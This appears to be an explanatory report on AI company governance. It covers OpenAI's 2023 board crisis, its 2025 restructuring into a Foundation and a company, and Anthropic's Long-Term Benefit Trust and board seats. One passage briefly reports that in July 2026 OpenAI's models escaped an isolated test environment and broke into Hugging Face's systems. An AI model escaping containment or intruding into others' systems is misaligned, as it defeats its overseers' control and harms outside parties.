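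But the directors did not choose those successors freely. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo produced texts from the weekend in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed candidates who would suit all three of them. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance before returning, and that the board that fired him had appointed the new members and rehired him (*Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*). The directors made the appointments, but Altman and Microsoft strongly influenced whom they could appoint if they wanted him back. Musk's court complaint, published by HackerNoon, goes further, alleging that Microsoft and Altman forced the majority out and handpicked their replacements, but the texts do not show that they could dictate the result.

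The board had the legal power to make decisions that a court would treat as valid, but Altman, his staff and Microsoft had enough practical leverage to make those decisions too damaging for the board to maintain. No law stopped the directors from giving way. Aprill and colleagues note that Delaware's attorney general could have acted to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose, but that the state seldom interferes in how nonprofits run themselves.

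### Where the leverage came from

The strongest evidence concerns the staff. OpenAI's value lay largely in the people who knew how to build and run its models, and Microsoft had offered them a place to keep working together. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they might not have had to start from scratch. Other labs wanted them too, and Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk's company.

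Directors reacted differently to the threat. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. The reply has some logic for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, not to keep a company going. Sutskever disagreed, and said at the trial that he had changed sides because he "didn't want it to be destroyed" (WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

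No one can know how many of the employees who signed the letter would have left. After his return, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Signing carried little risk once nearly everyone else had signed, and some signatories may have been counting on the board to give in. The directors could not know how many would leave either, and if even half the researchers had gone, rebuilding would have been very hard.

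The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing stakes, at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, that would have let employees sell their claims on future profits for cash. The day after his dismissal, the news site The Information reported that the sale was in jeopardy. Aprill and colleagues argue that the letter would have meant more if its signers had not had this financial interest in the outcome.

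The sale is a fair reason for caution, but nobody has shown that it decided the matter. It gave employees a better reason to sign the letter than to carry out its threat to quit, because quitting would have put their payout at risk. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his stake when he changed sides. By the 2026 trial, his stake was worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion, though both had grown greatly since 2023.

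Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing may also have put pressure on the board, which would have needed Microsoft's help to rebuild if it lost its staff. But the trial evidence described here includes no threat to withhold computing. On the day of the dismissal, Microsoft told the Associated Press that it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023). Its job offer weakened the board more, because it gave employees a credible alternative. This fits the CMA's view that Microsoft did not drive the crisis.

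The nonprofit's goals also affected how much the dependence on computing mattered. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, agreed at the trial that commercial AI products needed a great deal of computing, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A board that took this view could have accepted a much smaller OpenAI. It would then have kept control of the organisation, while many of OpenAI's researchers built advanced AI elsewhere, outside the nonprofit's control.

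### The outside review

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had the legal discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

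WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had dismissed Altman. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving him a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

Toner had also denied wanting to slow OpenAI's work, in a statement that Robison (2023) quotes. But the finding about safety needs careful reading, because one complaint was that Altman had misled the board about safety processes. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them, so a breakdown of trust could be a safety problem even if no particular product had alarmed the board.

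There are also reasons not to treat the review as conclusive. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and Taylor had discussed the new board with Altman beforehand. OpenAI never published the full report (OODAloop, 2024). However, Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, and former directors have since confirmed under oath much of the criticism of their process.

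After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman his seat back and elected three more directors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Was the board powerless or badly prepared?

Many observers concluded that the nonprofit board lacked real control because it could not in practice dismiss Altman. Aprill and colleagues wrote that Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, call the episode a "management coup" and link it to the strains of combining a nonprofit with a for-profit business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still drew the lesson that formal oversight of AI companies may be weaker than it looks.

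The competing explanation is that the board had enough power and used it badly. Toner acknowledged at the trial that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman, pulled their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. Sutskever had not checked Murati's claims with most of the people named in his memo. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

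The directors kept quiet beforehand because Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". But that does not explain why they said so little afterwards. In public, they spoke only in general terms about Altman's lack of candour and transparency, and Shear had to ask them for evidence. Toner did not give a long public account until May 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

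Choosing Murati as interim chief executive was probably the board's most damaging mistake. Her complaints had helped persuade the directors to fire Altman, but the directors had not made sure she would defend the decision. She wanted the board to justify it to the staff, while Toner thought only Murati's support could do that. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". An interim chief executive who explained on the first day why she agreed with the board might have kept many employees from signing the letter.

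The evidence that the board prepared poorly is strong, partly because it comes from the directors themselves. But better preparation would not have removed the underlying problem, which was that the staff were free to leave and Microsoft could hire them. A fuller explanation might have persuaded more staff to stay, but nobody can say whether enough would have.

The old board still controlled the votes, so Altman could not return until the directors agreed. They could not keep him out, but they used that power to bargain over the terms of his return. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for more than three months, and the new directors had to commission an outside review.

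In late 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company, according to Ebrahim. They still could not elect a director, but the terms gave them some leverage because OpenAI would owe a large debt if the board refused to change the structure. OpenAI abolished the profit caps when it reorganised in October 2025, while the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board.

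## Who appoints and removes OpenAI's directors now?

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove any of them at any time. Other shareholders can remove a few directors with two thirds of the vote, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. All nine of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board, so most of the people with power over the Group's board are also members of it.

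### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI, while the nonprofit would have held a minority stake and funded charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) puts the stake then under discussion at about $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined this plan and then a revised one that left the nonprofit in control. After OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the revised plan in court.

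OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, whose investors hold ordinary shares instead of capped claims on profit. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company.

| Shareholder | Stake at closing | Approximate value | Appoints directors? |
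| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Yes, all of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion | No |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | No |

Microsoft's financial stake was therefore slightly larger than the Foundation's. Each existing holder's percentage shrinks when OpenAI Group issues shares to new investors, but the stake can still gain value. By September 2026, the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

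The Foundation's warrant would give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price, the more shares it would get. If no new shares were issued, a tenfold rise would make OpenAI Group worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. That concern is weaker if only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, as OpenAI's description suggests, because reaching the target early would bring the Foundation no extra shares. But the Foundation already owns shares, so it gains from a higher price anyway.

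### What the Class N shares do

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors comes from its Class N shares, not its financial stake. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) covers both powers, and Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment.

The OpenAI Foundation's board chooses OpenAI Group's directors, and the Foundation, as the only voter, elects them. Investors do not nominate candidates or vote on them. In July 2026, for example, the Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American financial company BNY, were joining both boards. The Foundation can also remove a director without waiting for an annual meeting.

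OpenAI Group's board could weaken this power if it were free to issue more Class N shares to someone else, or to give investors' shares a vote on directors. The California agreement therefore requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group can:

- issue more Class N shares;
- create new shares that vote on directors, or give existing shares that vote;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder, including through a merger;
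- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets.

As an exception to the rule on new voting shares, OpenAI Group can issue Class B common stock to pay for acquisitions, and can authorise more of it, without the Foundation's approval. This exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote on directors. Since only the Foundation can appoint directors, the vote is probably on removing them.

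Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up its Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to an amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors.

### What other shareholders can vote on

The California agreement describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, because the charter also lets shareholders remove a director. This takes a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the charter's fifth article. However, the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

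Even this limited power is more than Delaware law's default, which leaves removal without cause to the class that elected the director.

Investors should also have the usual shareholder votes on mergers and other major changes, except where the charter restricts them. The most important changes also need the Foundation's approval, so investors can help block a sale of the company but cannot force one if the Foundation objects.

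Some investors may have additional vetoes. OpenAI describes everyone's shares as the same type of stock, but the charter authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Those shares may carry protective provisions like Vera's at the invented firm. Such provisions could give an investor leverage over a deal, but not the right to appoint a director.

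### Could investors with 60% of the company replace the board?

Suppose a group of investors with 60% of the economic ownership of OpenAI Group wants a new board. For simplicity, assume that stakes are the same as in October 2025 and that each share has one vote on removing a director. The group must include Microsoft, because employees and the other investors together hold only 47%.

In an ordinary Delaware company with one class of shares, the group could usually replace the whole board by written consent. At OpenAI Group, the group's 60% is not enough to remove even one director. It would need another 6.7% of the company, nearly half of the 14% held by neither the group nor the Foundation. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal needs support from holders of about 90% of the other shares, so Microsoft could block it by withholding its support.

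If the group did reach two thirds, it could remove three of the nine directors. The Foundation would then fill the three seats. The California agreement doesn't prohibit it from reappointing the same people, although doing so would probably cause a public fight and perhaps a lawsuit. The group could remove three more directors a year later and the last three a year after that, but it would not choose any of the successors.

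| What the group wants to do | What it needs | Is 60% enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint a director | The Class N shares | No |
| Remove up to three directors in twelve months | Two thirds of the shareholder vote | No, it needs 6.7% more |
| Remove all nine directors at once | The Class N shares | No |
| Give ordinary shares a vote to elect directors | A board proposal, a shareholder vote and the Foundation's approval | No |
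| Block a merger that the board proposes | Enough votes to prevent a majority | Yes, under the default rule |
| Sue over how directors balance competing interests | 2% of the shares | Yes |

The group's best option would be to persuade the Foundation. The group could refuse to invest more, or use Microsoft's commercial relationship with OpenAI as leverage. Investors and staff used similar pressure to get a new board in 2023, also without a vote.

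Not For Private Gain objects to giving investors any power to remove directors, because they could use it against directors who seem too committed to the mission. Even a failed attempt might make a director more cautious. But removing a director would require nearly all the investors to agree, and the Foundation could appoint a replacement with the same views. The power is therefore more useful for removing one very unpopular director than for changing the company's direction.

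### The conditions on how directors decide

The two attorneys general do not appoint any directors, but they obtained conditions on how directors make decisions. For example, a charter clause lets directors consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, instead of balancing interests as a PBC board usually does.

Suppose OpenAI could reduce a serious security risk by delaying a model, at a cost of $2 billion in revenue. In an ordinary business decision, the directors could count the $2 billion as a loss to shareholders, but in this one they have to ignore it. A director could still argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to carry out its mission, so the rule works only if directors apply it honestly.

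It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The coalition wants to know, for example, whether OpenAI's Pentagon contract went to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It also regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests could conflict with the mission.

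The committee can halt releases. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general that a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group would give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The rest of the committee's authority comes from a decision by the nonprofit's board on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the decision, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee may demand.

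The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all meetings of its board and board committees and receives the information its directors regularly get. According to Inside Philanthropy, the committee also includes Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, who sit on both boards and therefore judge the safety of models from a company they help to run.

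A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets that test. Only independent directors can sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

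### Who sits on the two boards?

By December 2026, OpenAI's announcements put eleven people on the Foundation's board and nine on OpenAI Group's. Bret Taylor chairs both.

| Person | Background | Foundation board | OpenAI Group board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director | Director |
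| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Doctor and former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Director | Director |
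| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist, chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Director | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Director | Non-voting observer |

Of the three directors who made up the board after the 2023 settlement, only Larry Summers has left.

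The newest director, Paul Christiano, led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation also gave him a seat on the Safety and Security Committee. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will take no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations.

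Christiano's appointment appears to meet one of the attorneys general's conditions. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, who was not also a director of OpenAI Group. Under the California agreement, this must be a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, in which case Christiano would not count. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the condition as requiring at least two Foundation directors who are not on OpenAI Group's board, and his appointment satisfies that.

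Kolter and Christiano cannot replace OpenAI Group's board by themselves. If the Foundation's board decides by ordinary majority, it needs six of its eleven votes to remove any OpenAI Group director, so at least four must come from people who also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in 2026, found that OpenAI Group's bylaws require the votes of two thirds of the non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Altman is the only employee on the board, so dismissing him would take six of the other eight directors' votes. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

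The Foundation could get around this rule. Six of its eleven directors could replace the members of OpenAI Group's board who supported Altman, and the new board could then dismiss him. This would be legal but highly visible, and staff and investors would have time to organise against it.

### Do the directors oversee themselves?

Critics argue that the Foundation's control means little when almost the same people sit on both boards. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim goes too far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though it could not make the decision last.

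Not For Private Gain argues that a director of both the Foundation and the company has to weigh shareholders' interests in one role and put the mission first in the other, and that even a conscientious person may struggle to switch between the two. If most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them becomes "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the public, though it would still protect the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

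OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. *Built to benefit everyone* also describes the company's structure as the strongest form of mission-focused governance in the industry. Having the same people on both boards has a practical benefit, because directors who regularly work with the company's managers know much more than outsiders who see only what managers choose to show them. Two separate boards could also spend months fighting over who was in charge. But the Foundation needs to be willing to overrule OpenAI Group at times, and it is hard to see how often that will happen when nine people sit on both boards and would have to overrule their own decisions.

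The best evidence that the Foundation sometimes intervenes is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said nobody had objected. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

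The coalition's September 2026 report found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own. The Safety and Security Committee therefore seemed to depend on part-time directors to check a company with thousands of employees. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". This fits the coalition's concern that OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation mainly as a charity that makes grants.

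The coalition also questioned the directors' independence. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, and OpenAI features both companies as customers on its website. The report argues that a majority of directors have business ties or investments that could affect their judgment when profit and the mission conflict. A customer's chief executive has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI's managers, which can make it harder to challenge them, even though that executive might well want safer products rather than more risk-taking.

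These questions became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There had been warning signs since May. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee will oversee its investigation, but outsiders do not know whether managers had told the committee about those signs. The committee can halt a release, but it can use that power well only if it learns of such problems in time.

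Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments and rated three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the promise of resources for the Foundation, and the independent majority. It rated thirteen as kept or presumably kept, and was unsure about most of the others. The coalition is not neutral, since it campaigned against the restructuring. It also had to rely on public information, and the Foundation may have oversight staff it has not announced. The report predates the appointment of Christiano, who has the expertise the coalition had asked for in a director. However, he has only one of eleven votes, and no vote at OpenAI Group.

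### What would a stock market listing change?

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. In June 2026, it submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC but said it had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list its shares in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

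Altman then ruled out going public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that he said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. On 8 December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said 2027 was the most likely time. *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and that the company was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026. Spending at this rate gives OpenAI a strong reason to sell shares to the public, even if the timing is awkward.

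If OpenAI Group went public with its Class N shares unchanged, even an investor who bought every publicly traded share could not appoint a director. The company would probably count as a controlled company, which stock exchanges exempt from some of their rules on board independence. Its promise to the attorneys general to keep an independent majority would still apply.

Selling new shares could make the two-thirds vote to remove directors slightly easier to win. If OpenAI Group sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, and removing a director against its wishes would take about 87% of the other shares, down from about 90%. But many small shareholders never vote, so a removal campaign might become harder if the charter requires two thirds of all shares rather than two thirds of those voted.

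Public shareholders would get the disclosures that any listed company must make. They would also face a lower threshold, $2 million, for suing over how directors balance competing interests. The registration statement would have to describe the rights of each share class, including the Class N shares and any limits on removing directors.

OpenAI could still change its share structure before it lists. New shares with a vote on directors would generally require the Foundation's written approval, and the coalition Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish any approval it gives. The coalition has also asked OpenAI to confirm that, after a listing, the Foundation will keep its power over directors and the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights. The committee's rights may need particular attention because its right to approve OpenAI Group's actions comes from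 an unpublished contract.

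## How did a trust with no financial stake come to choose most of Anthropic's board?

In 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to let a group of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect a growing number of its directors. The Trust gained the right to choose a majority in November 2024, but its appointees did not form one until April 2026. A resignation ended that majority less than six weeks later. As of October 2026, no trustee sits on Anthropic's board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's.

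### Why the founders wanted a trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that shareholders' powers over directors, and the practice of paying directors in shares, push a board towards shareholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the harm it causes. Anthropic expected AI's effects on third parties, which economists call externalities, to be unusually large, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole. It also thought that laws had not caught up.

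Becoming a PBC solved only part of the problem, because a PBC's directors still answer only to shareholders. So the founders created the Trust, which the announcement called "a different kind of stockholder", with power over board seats but no money at stake. They wanted it for rare, extreme situations, such as when a company has to choose between checking a new model for catastrophic risks and being first to market. They did not expect it to get involved in everyday commercial decisions.

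The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first main investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by three of those lawyers (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), describes the result.

### What a purpose trust is

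In most trusts, trustees hold property, such as savings a parent sets aside for a child, for particular people who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Delaware law also allows purpose trusts, which have an aim instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust that holds the company's Class T stock, and its purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their votes to make sure Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects.

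Since the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else has to be able to enforce its terms. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. They mention no such right for the public. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the website AI Lab Watch, worried that shareholders could use the right to control the trustees. The concern eased in the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) after an independent person said that enforcement matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules, though nobody there had verified this.

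The Trust has seats for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They own no shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. A Delaware trust company is an additional trustee with narrow administrative powers, mainly to keep the Trust under Delaware law.

### Class T shares and the planned timetable

Anthropic created the Class T shares when it closed its Series C financing, a round of venture investment, in 2023. Only the Trust could hold them, and they entitled it to very little money. At the same time, the company created one board seat for Series C and later investors, and promised trustees with no investment in the company the power to choose most of the board.

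The Trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on the passage of time or the amount Anthropic had raised. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported in June 2024 that the Trust would get its second seat that July and its third in November. Counting back eight months from November puts the board's $6 billion finding around March 2024, when Amazon completed its first investment. Raising money from investors therefore brought the Trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

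Anthropic gave two reasons for giving the Trust its power over the board in stages. The Trust was an experiment, and a gradual start left time to correct mistakes. The company also believed that young firms work best when few people have to agree on decisions, and that the need for outside checks grows with a firm's effect on society.

### The appointments, one by one

The Trust filled its seats much more slowly than the charter allowed. The table lists Chris Liddell as the Trust's appointee, which is likely but not certain.

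| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Its appointees among directors in office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | The Trust gets the right to its first seat | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins and Luke Muehlhauser leaves | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| July 2024 | The right to a second seat begins | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | The right to a third seat begins | 3 | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 | 2 of 5 |
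| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | At least 3 | 3 of 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Jay Kreps leaves | 4 | 3 of 6 |

Kreps was chief executive of Confluent, a data software company. Muehlhauser left to concentrate on his work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and his departure kept the board at four. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined on 28 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft. Narasimhan, a doctor who runs the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026, by which time the board had grown to seven seats. Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board".

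Anthropic did not name those directors, and outsiders disagreed about the fourth. One view, in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, was that Anthropic had counted its president, Daniela Amodei, because her seat had passed to the Trust in November 2024 and the trustees had never replaced her. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, infers by elimination that it was Liddell, because the later charter leaves two seats to common shareholders and the two Amodeis fill them. The announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust. If Amodei was the fourth, the majority depended on a co-founder whom the trustees had not picked. The term "Trust-appointed" fits Liddell better, but that does not prove Anthropic counted him.

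Critics complained about delays from the beginning. AI Lab Watch asked why the Trust had elected Kreps only in May 2024 when the plan was to elect someone in September 2023. In a later, longer delay, the Trust went 17 months after November 2024 without choosing a majority of the board, although it was entitled to.

One explanation for the delays is that the charter allowed the Trust to fill each seat from a certain date but didn't require it to do so by then. A good candidate may also need months to leave another job or sell shares in a competitor, which could reasonably explain the first delay but is less convincing for one of 17 months. The trustees may have been happy with the existing directors and so had no reason to hurry. Anthropic had promised only that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, and Narasimhan's appointment came 13 months before the final date in the charter.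 Publishing the timetable also reassured one commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, who called the 2024 dates encouraging and stopped asking to see the milestones, but was still concerned about investors' power over the Trust.

### Seven seats and a casting vote

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026, as it prepared to list its shares. In early October, the board looked like this:

| Who elected the director | Seats | Directors |
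| --- | --- | --- |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders with a vote | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat vacant |

The vacant seat had belonged to Kreps, who resigned on 22 May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, loops suggests. The resignation left six directors, so votes could tie. If they did, the charter gave the chief executive an extra vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

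Suppose the three directors chosen by the Trust wanted to delay a model, while the Amodeis and Razavi wanted to release it. The vote would be three to three, and Dario Amodei could use his extra vote to approve the release. If the Trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who also favoured a delay, the delay would win by four votes to three.

Amodei's conflict of interest would have denied him the extra vote on his own dismissal. But a motion needs more than half of the votes, so it would still have failed at three to three if he had voted at all. Directors don't always vote in blocs, and Razavi or one of the Amodeis might have agreed with the Trust's appointees. The trustees could also have ended the risk of a tie by appointing a fourth director, but they had left that seat empty for more than four months by the time loops urged them to fill it.

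### How the investors' director lost a veto

Razavi, of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, held the board seat that Anthropic created for investors in 2023. The charter called the holder of this seat the Electing Preferred Director. For a time, this director had much more influence than one vote in seven would normally give.

By March 2025, under the charter, some board decisions could need the approval of either Razavi or at least 61% of the directors in office. These decisions were listed in an unpublished contract, the investors' rights agreement. The threshold was just high enough to stop the Trust's appointees from acting alone, since three directors out of five are 60% and four out of seven are 57%. If Razavi objected, they needed the vote of at least one director from outside their group, for a total of four votes on a board of five or five on a board of seven.

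How much this limited the Trust depended on which decisions the contract listed. If it listed only new debt or share sales, the clause was an ordinary protection for investors. If it included dismissing the chief executive, the Trust's majority could not have dismissed him without the support of Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

The September 2026 charter no longer has the 61% clause, and loops found only one special power left there for the investors' director. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of shares without Razavi's approval, such as those for a new employee option plan, preferred shareholders would be protected against dilution, typically by being able to convert their stock into more common shares. This makes issuing those shares without Razavi's approval more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The investors' rights agreement may have given Razavi other powers.

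### Notice, information and advice

Anthropic must also tell the trustees before it takes certain important steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. The company called these rights "protective provisions", a term that in venture capital usually means a veto, but the trustees are only entitled to notice. From July 2024, the company had to give them five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but didn't know how much trouble that would cause the company.

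Five days' notice is short, but it gives the Trust some time to act. The Trust holds all the Class T stock, so it can remove one of its directors by written consent, though finding a good replacement in that time would be much harder. More realistically, the trustees could use the notice to try to persuade the directors they had already appointed.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Published readings of the charter support this only indirectly, in that the Trust can choose a majority of the board and that majority can block decisions. Any direct veto would have to come from one of the agreements that outsiders had not seen.

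A separate agreement lets the trustees ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets safety tests and safeguards for more capable models. Under that policy, the company also promised in 2024 to give the trustees test results promptly and to report to them quarterly on any failures to follow the policy. This gives the trustees a better chance of spotting a problem than most shareholders have, though they still rely on the company's staff to report it.

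The trustees also advise the board and managers, particularly on AI's risks and its effects on society. When the economist Ben Bernanke became a trustee, for instance, he was to help with Anthropic's economic research. Their advice is not binding. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the October registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

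### Who are the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees after a year-long search. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still there in October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
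| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
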